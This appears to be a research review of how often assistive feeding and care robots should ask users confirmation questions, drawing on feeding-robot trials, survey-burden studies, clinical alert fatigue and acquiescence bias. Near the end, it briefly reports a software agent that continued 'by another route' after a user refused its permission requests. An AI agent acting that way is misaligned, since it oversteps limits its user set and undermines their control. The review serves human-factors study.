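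The team also tested the main version at home with two people who need help to eat, a 48-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis and a 47-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. Both were more satisfied with the selective robot than with the other two. One said that, because they use a tablet every day, a few more questions took little extra effort, but they still rated the robot that always asked as more effort. The other was frustrated by the time the robot took, which increased when it failed more often, and said that this added to the workload. A robot that doesn't ask questions can therefore be a burden too, and the workload questions in the first trial could easily miss this.

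Another way to reduce questions is for the robot to infer what the person wants. *Control Without Control* (2026) reports on two assistive systems that do this, including a feeding robot in a study called WAFFLE. All seven relevant comments from that study described less mental or physical work because people no longer had to coordinate with the robot explicitly. Seven comments are thin evidence, but they fit with what people said about the second system, which was that they had to compensate for the fixed actions of a version that did not adapt to them. The adaptive systems reduced people's work only when the robot adapted in the way they expected.

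## Laboratory comparisons of robots that ask more and robots that decide more

A robot that asks less also leaves the person fewer decisions, and some people want to make them themselves. The trials of LinUCB-QG focused mainly on workload and success. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had earlier tested a feeding robot that could ask at every step or decide some steps alone, and asked people how much control they felt they had over the meal.

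### Seven bites, three of them with mistakes

The ten wheelchair users in this experiment had already tried the robot's voice and screen interfaces. Each then took seven bites of fruit, one at low autonomy and six at partial autonomy. In the partial-autonomy bites, the robot took over the pick-up, the timing or the transfer. Participants tried each of these three versions twice, first working properly and then with a deliberate mistake, which the robot corrected on its next try.

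After each bite, participants rated their control over the meal, how much effort it took compared with the fully autonomous version, and whether they would use such a robot daily. They had used the fully autonomous version only in the earlier experiment, so they made that comparison from memory.

Participants agreed that low autonomy took more effort than full autonomy. Automating one step did not reduce the effort, perhaps because it saved only one of the four inputs per bite. That would save 40 inputs over a 40-bite meal, but no participant ate a whole meal this way.

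Despite the effort, participants tended to prefer the low-autonomy robot for daily use. None of the differences between levels was statistically significant, however, and the design favoured asking because either fork angle worked, so no participant's answer led to a dropped piece of fruit, while each automated version was shown making a mistake once.

Eight more people with impairments watched videos of an actor using the robot. The table gives their average intention to use each version, on a five-point scale.

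| Version | Without a mistake | With a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Robot asks at every step | 4.00 | not shown |
| Robot chooses how to pick up | 3.57 | 3.43 |
| Robot chooses when to approach | 4.14 | 3.86 |
| Robot chooses how to transfer | 4.00 | 3.57 |

On a scale that probably measures enjoyment, the robot that asked at every step had the lowest average, 3.29, compared with 4.14 for the one that chose how to pick up the food and made no mistake. These differences are not significant. Viewers also had no buttons to press, so they could only imagine the effort of answering.

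Participants in the laboratory said they would accept pick-up errors about 30% of the time and transfer errors about 25% of the time in return for more autonomy. In a 40-bite meal, that means 12 failed pick-ups or 10 failed transfers. In Banerjee's trial, the silent robot failed in 62% of its attempts and LinUCB-QG failed in 32%. If the tolerance figures are right, a robot that succeeds in 70% of its pick-up attempts may not need to ask how to pick up food.

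But people gave these figures after seeing mistakes that the robot corrected immediately, and they might be less patient with a robot that drops the same slice of banana three times. They also failed to notice one mistake, a five-second delay before the robot approached an open mouth.

### Why no significant preference is not indifference

An experiment with ten people can easily miss a preference that matters. Suppose people's ratings average half a point higher for a robot that asks more than for one that decides more, and that this difference has a standard deviation of one point across people. An experiment with ten participants would then find a significant difference only about 29% of the time. The team would need about 34 participants to find it 80% of the time. Even if the average difference among the ten people were exactly zero, the true average could plausibly be as much as 0.7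 points in either direction.

An average difference can also be close to zero because people disagree. If five people rate the robot that asks more one point higher and five rate it one point lower, the average difference is zero even though everyone has a preference. A designer who concluded that the choice doesn't matter would give half the users the robot they like less.

The participants' comments show that they wanted different things. P1, who has quadriplegia from an injury at the top of the neck, said "I didn't like having it do step by step". P4 wanted the robot to ask only after failures, which would suit P1 too if it rarely failed. But P4 also liked the way the robot recovered by itself and "tried something new every time", which is not entirely consistent with wanting it to ask after failures. Neither man's comments explain why the ratings leaned towards the robot that asked most.

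The six participants with greater limitations scored significantly higher than the other four on the autonomy items for control and effort, and on the average of all the items (p below 0.03), but not on daily use. These scores don't mean that the group wanted more autonomy. A higher effort score appears to mean more effort, so they may have felt both more in control and more burdened.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with milder limitations expect more of a robot. People with fewer alternatives may also rate it more generously. P2, a participant with quadriplegia, said that the robot's limitations wouldn't stop him from using it, because it "totally beats going hungry". The analysis, as described, doesn't account for each person having given several ratings, so the p-value may be too small.

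### Steering the arm or pointing at the object

Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, gave people much longer to get used to a robot. Ten people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm for one to two hours a week over three weeks to fetch six household objects from two shelves, one at counter height and one near the floor. Most of them could not grasp any of the objects unaided.

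The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two modes. In manual mode, the person moved the gripper in every direction, turned it and tilted it. In autonomous mode, they clicked on an object in the camera picture and the arm fetched it. The robot asked no questions in either mode, so the experiment provides only indirect evidence about confirmation questions. It shows how satisfied people are when they do more or less of the work.

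At the end, participants rated the arm's effect on their lives, from −3 (very negative) to +3 (very positive).

| Scale | Autonomous | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 2.18 |
| Adaptability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Average | 2.00 | 2.19 |

The autonomous group worked faster and used fewer commands, but the manual group was slightly more satisfied on average. In interviews, people said they could benefit from the robot's autonomy but also liked being in charge when they steered it.

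The gap of 0.19 is too small to show that people preferred steering. If each group had five members, the gap's standard error would be about 0.32. No participant tried both modes, so none could compare them. The result counts against the assumption that saving people effort must make them more satisfied, though a real benefit could have gone undetected in groups this small.

In the autonomous group, people who had to give more commands were much less satisfied (a correlation of −0.90). In the manual group, the correlation was only −0.30. Kim's team concluded that people tolerate their own poor performance better than the robot's. If so, a mistake is worse when the robot made the decision than when the person did, which makes asking more valuable. But satisfaction scores in the manual group hardly varied, which may be why the correlation was weak, and with only a handful of people, one person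 can strongly affect a correlation.

The journal version, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012), adds that people in manual mode improved a great deal with practice. By the end, the two groups took about the same time, although manual control still required significantly more effort. A single session would have exaggerated how slow manual control is. People might similarly get faster at answering a robot's questions, but a one-bite trial cannot show whether they do.

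*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) describes a study that directly measured people's sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions produce the result, when a system combined their steering with the robot's own. More robot autonomy improved performance but weakened this feeling, which a workload questionnaire would not measure.

People may also want to do one part of a task and hand over the rest. Karim, Nanavati and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Levels of Autonomy for Personalization in Assistive Robotics*, showed a man with quadriplegia simulated videos of three ways for a feeding robot to find his plate. He could steer the arm all the way, steer it roughly into place and let it finish, or leave everything to the robot. He preferred "getting it in the area and letting it take over from there", and said he would do this 99% of the time.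 His preference also depended on the robot's speed, as he would rather find the plate himself if the robot took more than 30 seconds to take over. This is one person's judgment of videos.

### Older adults and a robot at the table

Olatunji, Markfeld and colleagues tested questions more directly in *Improving the interaction of Older Adults with Socially Assistive Robots for Table setting* (2021). Fourteen healthy people aged 62 to 82 watched a robot arm set out a plate, a cup, a fork and a knife. For half of them, the robot asked on a screen which item to bring next and waited for the answer. For the others, it worked alone, though they could stop it at any time. The averages below are presumably in seconds, although the paper does not give the unit.

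| Average per session | Robot asks | Robot works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Length of session | 239 | 159 |
| Participant active | 31 | 2 |
| Robot idle | 156 | 89 |
| Looking at the robot | 176 | 136 |
| Looking at the screen | 36 | 19 |

Asking added about 80 seconds to the session, or 20 seconds per item, and the participant was active for about seven of those 20 seconds. Olatunji's team regards the longer session as a benefit because it kept people involved and most of them said they enjoyed it. They also interpret the extra time people spent looking at the robot as greater engagement. But people looked at the robot for a smaller share of the session when it asked (73%) than when it worked alone (86%). Each person tried only one version, so the experiment cannot show which they would have preferred.

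In *Levels of automation in a robot assistant for elder care* (Gutman, 2021), healthy adults aged 70 to 86 compared three ways of having the same kind of robot clear a table. In the first, the robot cleared everything once they had started it. In the second, it proposed each item and waited for their approval, so they answered a series of confirmation questions. In the third, it waited for them to choose each item.

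At the end, 11 people preferred the robot that worked alone, 7 the one that asked for approval, and 4 the one that left each choice to them. (The thesis gives the number of participants as both 21 and 22, but these figures add up to 22.) If people had no overall preference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 19% of the time. Half the participants wanted some say over each item, even though it hardly matters in this task whether the fork or the plate goes first. The satisfaction ratings barely distinguish the versions, because most people gave every version the top score.

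The order in which people tried the versions affected their satisfaction. Some who had been choosing items themselves were unhappy when the robot then decided for them, and one asked, "But why did the robot not ask me this time what I wanted?" The effect was clearest when people went from high or partial automation to choosing for themselves, and then to a robot that decided more. It did not stand out when people went step by step from choosing everything to choosing nothing. With six possible orders and about 22 people, only three or four would have tried each order, so the details are uncertain.

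A later article on the same task, *Evaluating levels of automation with different feedback modes* (2023), reports results from 27 older adults. High automation combined with spoken feedback produced the best overall interaction. For some people, hearing what the robot is doing may be a good substitute for being asked to confirm it.

People's preferences also depend on what else they are doing. In another of Gutman's experiments, 80 students assembled objects with a robot arm. Most preferred less automation when the task was complex and more automation when their workload was heavier. The students were young, healthy and not receiving care, but the result fits the common-sense idea that someone might welcome questions while eating alone and resent them while talking to friends.

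None of the people in these table and assembly experiments needed the robot's help. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, Olatunji, Shim and colleagues discussed with 12 people aged 60 to 97 who had such impairments what a household robot called Stretch should be able to do. Participants wanted it to do routine jobs by itself and to fetch a bottle of water on command without step-by-step control. They also wanted the final say, including the power to overrule its decisions. These were wishes about a future robot, so they don't show how often people would intervene in practice.

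### Being asked and being in control

One argument for asking holds even when the answer doesn't improve the robot's choice. Adults who can feed themselves decide what to eat next and when, and nobody checks whether they have chosen well. A robot that makes these decisions for a disabled person takes that freedom away, even if it always guesses right. The loss may be greater for someone who already has to fit in with carers' schedules and habits.

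Olatunji's team, which ran the table-setting study, gives a health reason for keeping older people involved, which is that they could lose abilities through disuse. This can conflict with the argument from control, because questioning people for their own good overrides their wishes if they want the robot to get on with the job. It is also unclear how much tapping a screen exercises those abilities.

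The reply to the argument from control is that control includes deciding what to leave to others, which a person can't do if they have to choose at every step. If a robot won't move until it gets an answer, the person has to pay attention whenever it asks and think about whatever it asks about. Someone with a human assistant can ask for a sandwich without specifying how to hold the knife, and most people would say that the person who asked is in charge.

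Several results suggest that a robot that asks more questions doesn't always give people more control, and that one that decides more can still support their independence. When the robot Simon asked questions constantly, the people teaching it felt that the robot controlled the lesson more than any other version did. P1 wanted to give just one command, yet he said of eating by himself that "feeding isn't a little thing it's a huge thing". For him, independence seems to have meant eating without another person's help, which a fully autonomous robot could provide. P2 said the robot gave him "a remarkable amount of independence", and P3 liked the idea of eating quietly alone.

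Much of the evidence for involving people more comes from studies in which they steered a robot arm. Kim's participants liked being in charge of the movement, and participants in the 2025 study had a weaker sense of agency when the robot took over more of it. Choosing between two fork angles on a menu might not be as satisfying. Gutman's results are more relevant to confirmation questions, since half the participants preferred a version in which they approved or chose each item.

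People may also give up decisions because making them is tedious. P1 and P3 complained that the feeding process was slow or lacked continuity, and P3 said there was "a lot of thinking going on". P1 might have minded the questions less if the robot had asked them quickly and moved at once. His dislike of going step by step is therefore stronger evidence about that robot than about how much he wants to decide in general.

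As a compromise, the robot can announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless the person objects. *Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* compares this with a robot that needs explicit agreement. Requiring agreement keeps people aware of what the robot is doing and in control of it, but takes more communication than letting them object. If they can only object, they may feel that the robot is taking over. The robot would also have to pause long enough for someone who uses switch scanning to object.

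The person could also decide what the robot asks about. One care recipient might want to choose every piece of food but not be asked about fork angles, while another might want to control only the speed. If a robot stops asking about something because it has learned the person's habits, it should tell them. Otherwise they may wonder, like Gutman's participant, why it no longer asks what they want.

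## Whether frequent questions make answers worse

A confirmation question gives people a say only if their answer reflects what they want. Frequent questions may lead people to answer faster and with less attention, or to say yes by default, which would make their answers a less reliable guide for the robot. Questions could be tiring without having this effect, since someone may hate the fortieth question and still answer it correctly. Faster answers alone are also weak evidence of lower reliability, because people get quicker at most things they practise.

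A tired person may also stop answering, but the robot can at least detect that, unlike a careless yes.

### The assumption of a perfect answer

No published study of a care robot appears to have tracked the accuracy of people's answers over a long series of questions. Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the person always names the best action. Their robot repeats the chosen action if it fails, so one careless answer could waste all three attempts at a slice of banana.

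Their trial results can't show whether the assumption was right. When the robot always asked, 13% of its attempts failed. Wrong answers may have caused some of these failures, but the best action can fail too. In the team's simulation, every answer was the best action by design, yet only 73% of attempts succeeded.

The team's online experiment would be a better source of evidence. Many of its questions had a correct answer, so someone could check whether errors became more common towards the end. Participants also rated how successful they had been, although the workload score excludes this rating.

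In *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* (Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki, 2019), 26 people taught a small humanoid robot that chose its questions in different ways. A hybrid strategy gave a good compromise between how well the robot learned and how much work the teaching took. In *EgoAsk*, people who taught a household robot found it less of a burden to keep track of what it had yet to learn when it asked questions. Interviews suggested that specific questions helped them see what was worth telling it. Questions can therefore make the information people give more useful, at least at first. Neither result shows whether answers become less accurate after dozens of questions.

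### Prompts on a phone

Psychologists have studied the problem more directly because some of their methods depend on frequent questions. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to report what they are feeling and doing. In *The effects of sampling frequency and questionnaire length on perceived burden*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues randomly assigned 163 students to receive a questionnaire of up to 30 or up to 60 items three, six or nine times a day for two weeks. This let the team separate the effect of frequent prompts from the effect of long questionnaires.

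More frequent prompts had no significant effect on burden, attention or completion, but a longer questionnaire worsened all three. Students rated the longer version 0.62 points more burdensome on a seven-point scale and reported paying 0.24 points less attention to it. The modelled completion rate for a woman prompted three times a day was 84% with the long version and 89% with the short one. Burden and reported carelessness did not grow significantly over the two weeks, though students completed fewer questionnaires as time went on.

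Nine short questionnaires a day contain up to 270 items in total, and three long ones contain up to 180. The total number of questions may therefore matter less than how many come at one sitting.

People who answer carelessly may also be careless when they rate their own attention, so on four days the team added an item that told students which answer to select. Students got it wrong on 19 of 528 occasions, which is too few to compare the groups, and four students accounted for 13 of those errors. Payment also rose from 40 to 80 euros with the number of prompts. This may have kept the most frequently prompted students attentive, an incentive that care recipients don't have.

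Ulitzsch, Viechtbauer and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Investigating the effect of experience sampling study design* and reached the opposite conclusion. They used the time students spent on each screen to separate attentive from careless answers. By this measure, more frequent prompts produced more careless answers and a steeper rise in carelessness from day to day. The length of the questionnaire made no difference.

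Much of this disagreement depends on what a fast answer means. Students with nine prompts a day got three times as much practice as those with three, so they may have become faster without becoming less careful. A model that classified these faster answers as careless would wrongly link carelessness to frequent prompts. Ulitzsch and colleagues found the same result with several versions of their model, but the carelessness it detected was not substantially related to failed attention checks, reported attention or missed questionnaires. With only 19 failed checks, a real relationship would have been hard to find, so this doesn't refute the model. Vogelsmeier, Siepe and colleagues (2025) found that different ways of detecting careless answers produced very different results.

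Other experiments don't resolve the matter, because their results don't show whether the answers were accurate. In *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden*, people who received more prompts reported a clearly higher burden (an average of 2.56, compared with 2.01) but completed almost the same share of them (68%, compared with 71%). Eisele's team cite an earlier experiment with 91 chronic pain patients, who are probably more like care recipients than students are. Those patients also found frequent prompts more of a burden but didn't answer fewer of them.

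There is better evidence that answers can get worse over time, whatever the cause. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, describe data from 706 adults whose response times fell by 32% over a week, with the steepest drop in the first nine prompts. In another study they cite, the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts. They stress that such changes can happen, not that they always do. *An Investigation of the Temporal Dynamics of Careless Responding* (2026) also found evidence that carelessness increased from day to day, in samples that included students, clinical patients and members of the public.

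A rise from 3% to 8% in the share of extremely fast answers would do little harm to a robot's decisions. If those answers to a yes-or-no question are pure guesses and all the others are right, reliability falls from 98.5% to 96%. If the right choice is worth 20 points more than the wrong one and the robot is 70% sure before asking, the value of asking falls from 5.7 to 5.2 points.

Eisele's team varied questionnaire length and prompt frequency, and a robot-fed meal only partly resembles each. Forty confirmation questions in an hour come in one sitting, like a long questionnaire, but each one interrupts the person again, like a frequent prompt. If length causes the harm, the robot should ask fewer questions at each meal, but if interruptions cause it, asking ten questions together before the meal could be better than spreading them out. The evidence doesn't yet favour either plan.

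### Alerts that clinicians stop accepting

Hospital software interrupts people while they are busy, as a care robot may interrupt someone at dinner. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drugs.

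Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. If a clinician with three reminders per visit accepts 20% of them, a similar clinician with six would accept about 7% (20% × 0.7³). Acceptance was also 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to acceptance.

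Ancker's team followed six new reminders and saw no steady decline in acceptance over time. But in an earlier study they cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

These results are observational. The analysis adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways. Acceptance is also a poor measure of accuracy, because a doctor who has already considered a vaccination and decided against it is right to dismiss a second reminder.

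Newer reviews report similar findings. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* covers 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance than those with fewer than 10. But people's reports of fatigue can be misleading. Some hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that useless alerts tired them less because they no longer relied on them. Similarly, a care recipient who reports little fatigue from a robot's questions may have stopped thinking about them.

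Overloaded clinicians tend to dismiss alerts, which amounts to saying no and is usually the quickest way back to the patient. For someone being fed by a robot, the quickest way back to eating is to say yes to "Shall I pick up the strawberry?" The hospital evidence therefore suggests that overloaded people drift towards whichever response is easiest, and designers can partly control which response that is.

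### Saying yes by habit or deference

When the easiest response is yes, people seem to give it without much thought. *Trained to accept?* reports a field experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool saw one of 12 versions of a request for consent. The more the request resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it blindly. The researchers presume that years of licence agreements had trained people to click. That is plausible, but the experiment varied how the request looked, not how many requests people had seen before.

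Users of software agents, which carry out tasks on a person's computer, now make similar complaints. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and some people had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. People chose to write about their experience, so the reports can't show how common automatic approval is. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A feeding robot that took 30 yeses in a row as permission to stop asking could mistake habit or fatigue for trust.

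People may say yes too often even when they aren't tired. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 1999 estimate that the effect is around 10% in people. One explanation is that people don't like to disagree with whoever they believe is in charge of the questionnaire. Care recipients may have more reason to defer than survey respondents, especially if the caregiver who set up the robot is in the room.

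Researchers who interview people with intellectual disabilities have long worried about acquiescence. The survey estimate doesn't show how strong acquiescence is in that group or in people with dementia, or whether anyone says yes more often as questions accumulate. Designers building a robot for these groups should measure acquiescence in them first.

### What a default yes does to a confirmation question

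Suppose the robot believes with probability p that someone wants the strawberry, and the only alternative is the apple. A person who wants the strawberry says yes. A person who wants the apple says yes anyway with probability a, and otherwise says no. The answer improves the robot's choice only when the person wants the apple and says no, so the question is worth

D × (1 − p) × (1 − a),

where D is how much better the right choice is than the wrong one. With D at 20 and p at 0.7, the question is worth 6 if nobody says yes by default and 3 if half of those who want the apple do.

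The table compares this habit with answering at random, using the same D and p.

| Share of answers given without attention | Value if inattentive people say yes | Value if they answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | 5.4 | 5 |
| 25% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0 |

Random answers do more harm than a default yes because they include false noes, which make the robot abandon a correct guess. The zero in the last row assumes that the robot knows how unreliable the answers are and ignores them. A default yes leaves the robot with the choice it would have made anyway, so the person only wastes the effort of answering and misses the chance to correct a mistake.

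If the burden of asking is 1, the question is worthwhile until a reaches about 83%. When the robot is 90% sure, the question is worth at most 2, so the limit falls to 50%. It therefore takes fewer default yeses to make confirmation pointless when the robot is already confident.

Average accuracy can be high even when people miss many of the robot's mistakes. With p at 0.7 and a at one half, 85% of answers are right, but half of the robot's mistakes get past the person. If the robot is right 95% of the time, someone who always presses yes will be too, though their answers will contain no information. Anyone testing reliability should therefore count the answers to wrong proposals separately.

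The robot can also give a yes too much weight. In the same example, a yes should raise its belief in the strawberry only from 70% to 82%. If the robot counts every yes as proof that it guessed correctly, it will estimate its own accuracy at 85% instead of the true 70%. A second yes should raise the belief to 90% if mistaken yeses are independent lapses, but leave it at 82% if the person says yes to everything.

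### Remedies and their evidence

One remedy is to offer a choice, such as "Apple or strawberry?", which can't be answered with a plain yes. But people may pick whichever option comes first or is already highlighted, which is tempting with switch scanning. If the robot shuffled the options, anyone who always takes the first would in effect be answering at random, which the table shows is worse than a default yes. Shuffling also makes attentive people reread the menu each time. No robot study appears to have compared the accuracy of yes/no questions and choices over a whole meal.

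There is better evidence for making no as easy to choose as yes. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2019) showed different cookie consent dialogs to 150 university students. Students who saw a default button agreed to more uses of their data than the control group did, remembered their choice less accurately and regretted it more often. For a feeding robot, this suggests making the yes and no buttons the same size and selecting neither in advance. Someone who uses scanning would still reach one button first, so a designer might put no first when a wrong yes could hurt the user.

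Saying no also has to change what the robot does. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person was unsure whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. If a care recipient rejects the strawberry and the robot responds with four more questions, they will soon learn that saying yes is quicker.

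Changing the wording could interrupt the habit. In *Trained to accept?*, polite requests and buttons that stressed that the choice was voluntary made people less likely to consent. But a lower consent rate doesn't necessarily mean that people's answers were more accurate, and new wording takes effort to read or hear. Some variations are also confusing. If a robot asks "Don't you want the strawberry?", a yes could mean that the person wants it or that they don't.

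When a risk is serious, the robot can word the question so that a careless yes leads to the safer action. "Could this dish contain nuts?" is better than "Is this dish free of nuts?" because a careless yes to the first makes the robot withhold the dish.

If frequent questions do the harm, the most direct remedy is to ask less often. Ancker's results suggest cutting repeated questions first. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that some software tools let people approve an action once or for a whole session. A care recipient could similarly tell the robot to keep the fork level until further notice. But broad permission can go too far, as the people who approved everything in advance discovered, so it should cover only choices that are easy to reverse.

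A feeding robot can also compare answers with what people do next. If someone says yes to a strawberry and then doesn't take the bite, the yes may have been careless, or they may have started talking or changed their mind. Eating the strawberry doesn't prove they wanted it either, since people don't correct every mistake.

The robot could test whether a person is paying attention by deliberately making a wrong proposal. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends this for people who approve the actions of software agents, and the system blocks the false action before it has any effect. A care robot might propose a food that the person has already ruled out, then stop before picking it up. It would need the person's agreement beforehand, because testing them secretly would be disrespectful. Ten tests would also be too few for a precise estimate. If someone said yes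 to five of them, their true probability of accepting a wrong proposal could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8. Tests like these are better suited to research than to everyday meals.

### An experiment that could settle it

A convincing experiment would have people who need help with eating use the robot at their own meals, with their usual input device. The robot would ask 40 confirmation questions in a randomly chosen half of the meals and 20 in the other half. Before each meal, participants would rule out several foods, and one in five of the robot's proposals would be for a ruled-out food. The robot would never serve that food, even if the participant said yes.

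The share of wrong proposals has to be the same in both kinds of meal. If the robot were wrong more often when it asked less, people might pay closer attention for that reason alone. The wrong proposals should also be split evenly between the first and second halves of the meal, so that the researchers can see whether people make more errors in their answers later in the meal.

The main measure would be how often people say yes to a ruled-out food late in the meal. Suppose this happens 10% of the time in meals with 20 questions and 30% of the time in meals with 40. If each person eats ten meals of each kind, and the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 12 participants would give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This is a small group for survey research, but 20 meals is a lot to ask of each participant.

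Researchers should also record incorrect "no" answers, missed answers and response times. Measuring response times can't replace measuring accuracy, because disengaged people do not always answer faster. In *Calling for Backup* (2026), children gradually disengaged from a robot that repeatedly failed to understand them, but they took longer to respond after each failure.

Preferences with no clear right answer, such as how fast the fork should move, need a different check. *FARPLS* (2024), a system for collecting people's preferences between robot movements, includes ten pairs of movements for checking whether a person's choices are consistent. A feeding study could offer the same few choices early and late in the meal. Some changes would be genuine, since a person who is nearly full may want the fork to slow down. The study should therefore compare the answers with those given at the same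 points in meals that had fewer questions.

Comparing days as well as meals would help separate fatigue from habit. If errors rise during each meal and fall back by the next, the robot should ask fewer questions per meal or save them for the start. If errors rise from week to week however many questions the robot asks per meal, the person has probably learned to press yes, and asking fewer of the same questions may not help.

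## Questions during real meals and daily life

The arm tested by Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* is one of the few research robots to have fed anyone a whole meal. Five people with motor impairments each used it to eat a meal of their choice in a university office or conference room. A sixth user, a man with quadriplegia who helped design the robot and co-authored the paper, ate in the cafeteria. All six need a caregiver's help to eat, although two can sometimes feed themselves. A researcher ate with each of them, so there was someone to talk to.

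The robot stops at certain points and waits for the person to press something in an app on their phone or tablet. It does not ask its questions aloud.

| Point in the bite | What the person does | Optional automatic substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the food | Taps it on a live picture of the plate | None |
| Checking the choice | Picks one of three outlines the robot suggests | None |
| After the pick-up | Sends the food on, or sends the arm back if the fork is empty | A camera checks the fork |
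| Before the approach | Tells the robot to come to the mouth | The robot goes once it has found the face |
| After the bite | Sends the fork away | A camera checks that the fork is empty |

This makes five inputs per bite, or two if all three substitutes are switched on. The camera check after the pick-up is a simple form of selective asking. If the robot's confidence that there is food on the fork stays at 0.75 or above for three seconds, the robot carries on. If it stays at 0.25 or below, the robot goes back to the plate. Otherwise, the robot waits for the person to decide.

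In the campus meals, only the automatic approach was available, so each bite took at least four inputs. One man ate 30 bites in 57 minutes, and the robot needed 34 attempts to pick them up. At three inputs per attempt and one or two more per bite eaten, he made roughly 130 to 160 inputs, or one every 21 to 26 seconds. He still rated the meal's workload at only 20 out of 100.

| How the person answered | Median time per bite | Median time to choose the food | Workload, 0 to 100 |
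|---|---|---|---|
| Voice control | 2 min 26 s | 22 s | 17.5 |
| Mouth joystick | 1 min 41 s | 10 s | 19.2 |
| Stylus | 1 min 10 s | about 6 s | 29.2 |
| Stylus | 1 min | about 6 s | 38.3 |
| Touch | 1 min 10 s | about 6 s | 20.0 |
| Touch | 1 min 15 s | about 6 s | 19.2 |

The scores are plain NASA-TLX averages. Only one of the six people scored above 37, the average across 41 earlier studies with "special-needs users". A large number of inputs therefore doesn't have to produce a high workload score, at least at a single meal.

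The highest score came from a man who can sometimes feed himself with a custom fork holder. The robot picked up a strawberry for him in only 4 of 17 attempts, and he rated his effort at 75 and his frustration at 50. His score probably reflects those failures, and having another way to eat, more than the questions. The other stylus user, who had to pull herself sideways by her wheelchair's armrest to tap the top of her phone, rated physical demand at 50. Moving the buttons lower on the screen might have helped her as much as removing some of them.

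The records of these meals also contain a little evidence about wrong answers. Across the six meals, the robot failed to pick up food 45 times, and twice the person sent the empty fork towards their mouth before noticing and calling it back. That is an error rate of about 4%, even though the answer was in plain view. Two errors are too few to show whether people became less careful as the meal went on.

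Automating a confirmation once caused a problem. The man who used voice control pressed "back" by mistake while the fork was at his mouth. The arm withdrew to the position where it detects faces, detected his, and immediately returned. This shows that an automatic step can undo an instruction the person has just given. The team fixed the fault before the next participant's meal.

### Five days at home

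The co-author who had eaten in the cafeteria then used the robot at home for five days in a row. He ate breakfast and dinner with it on the three days he spent in his wheelchair, and a snack and dinner on the two days he spent in bed. He could now use all the automatic settings and steer the arm himself. The paper doesn't report which settings he left on or any workload ratings from his home, but it does describe which decisions he wanted to make.

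If poor lighting made the robot bad at finding his face, he wanted to decide when the fork approached, because he did not want it "nearing my eyes". He did not want to tell the robot about furniture and other obstacles. "Totally automate that," he said. "Just the thought of it makes my head hurt."

When the robot couldn't find the user's face, he at first had to steer the fork to his mouth with several commands, which could be tiring. He then worked out a resting position for the arm from which a single press would swing the fork to his mouth. This removed most of the inputs, but he still decided when the fork came.

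At the start of every meal, he also checked the arm's main positions and adjusted them to suit the room. These were preference questions asked in advance, and he had to answer some of them again each time because the bed, plate, laptop and lighting kept changing.

The robot picked up at least 80% of the bites by itself in only five of the ten meals. The user said he would have been frustrated if it had kept failing and he could not take over, but with this system "it is within my control".

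FEAST, a feeding system that Jenamani and colleagues presented in 2025, has also been used at home for five days. Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira report in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) that two community researchers used it, after an earlier study of the needs of 21 people with disabilities. Users can tell the robot in their own words how they want it to behave, and a language model turns the request into changes to its program. They can also invent gestures to control it. In principle, someone tired of a confirmation could tell the robot to stop requesting it.

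*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who had used FEAST in earlier research triggered each bite themselves. One, a man with a spinal cord injury, nodded or used a web page, moving the cursor with a tracker that followed a reflective dot on his nose. The other, a woman with multiple sclerosis, used the web page with her left arm. Nodding is probably much less work than moving a cursor with the nose, though both can give the same answer.

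These two people have the same ages and diagnoses as the pair who tried Banerjee's selective feeding robot at home, and may be the same people. If so, much of the home evidence on feeding robots that ask questions may come from three people.

### The same question at a different moment

How much a robot's questions disturb a meal depends on more than their number. In the first of Bhattacharjee's two studies, the ten participants tended to prefer voice control when eating alone and a screen when eating in company. The robot needed the same information in both settings, but in company people were already using their voices to talk to someone else, which is why P2 complained about being interrupted.

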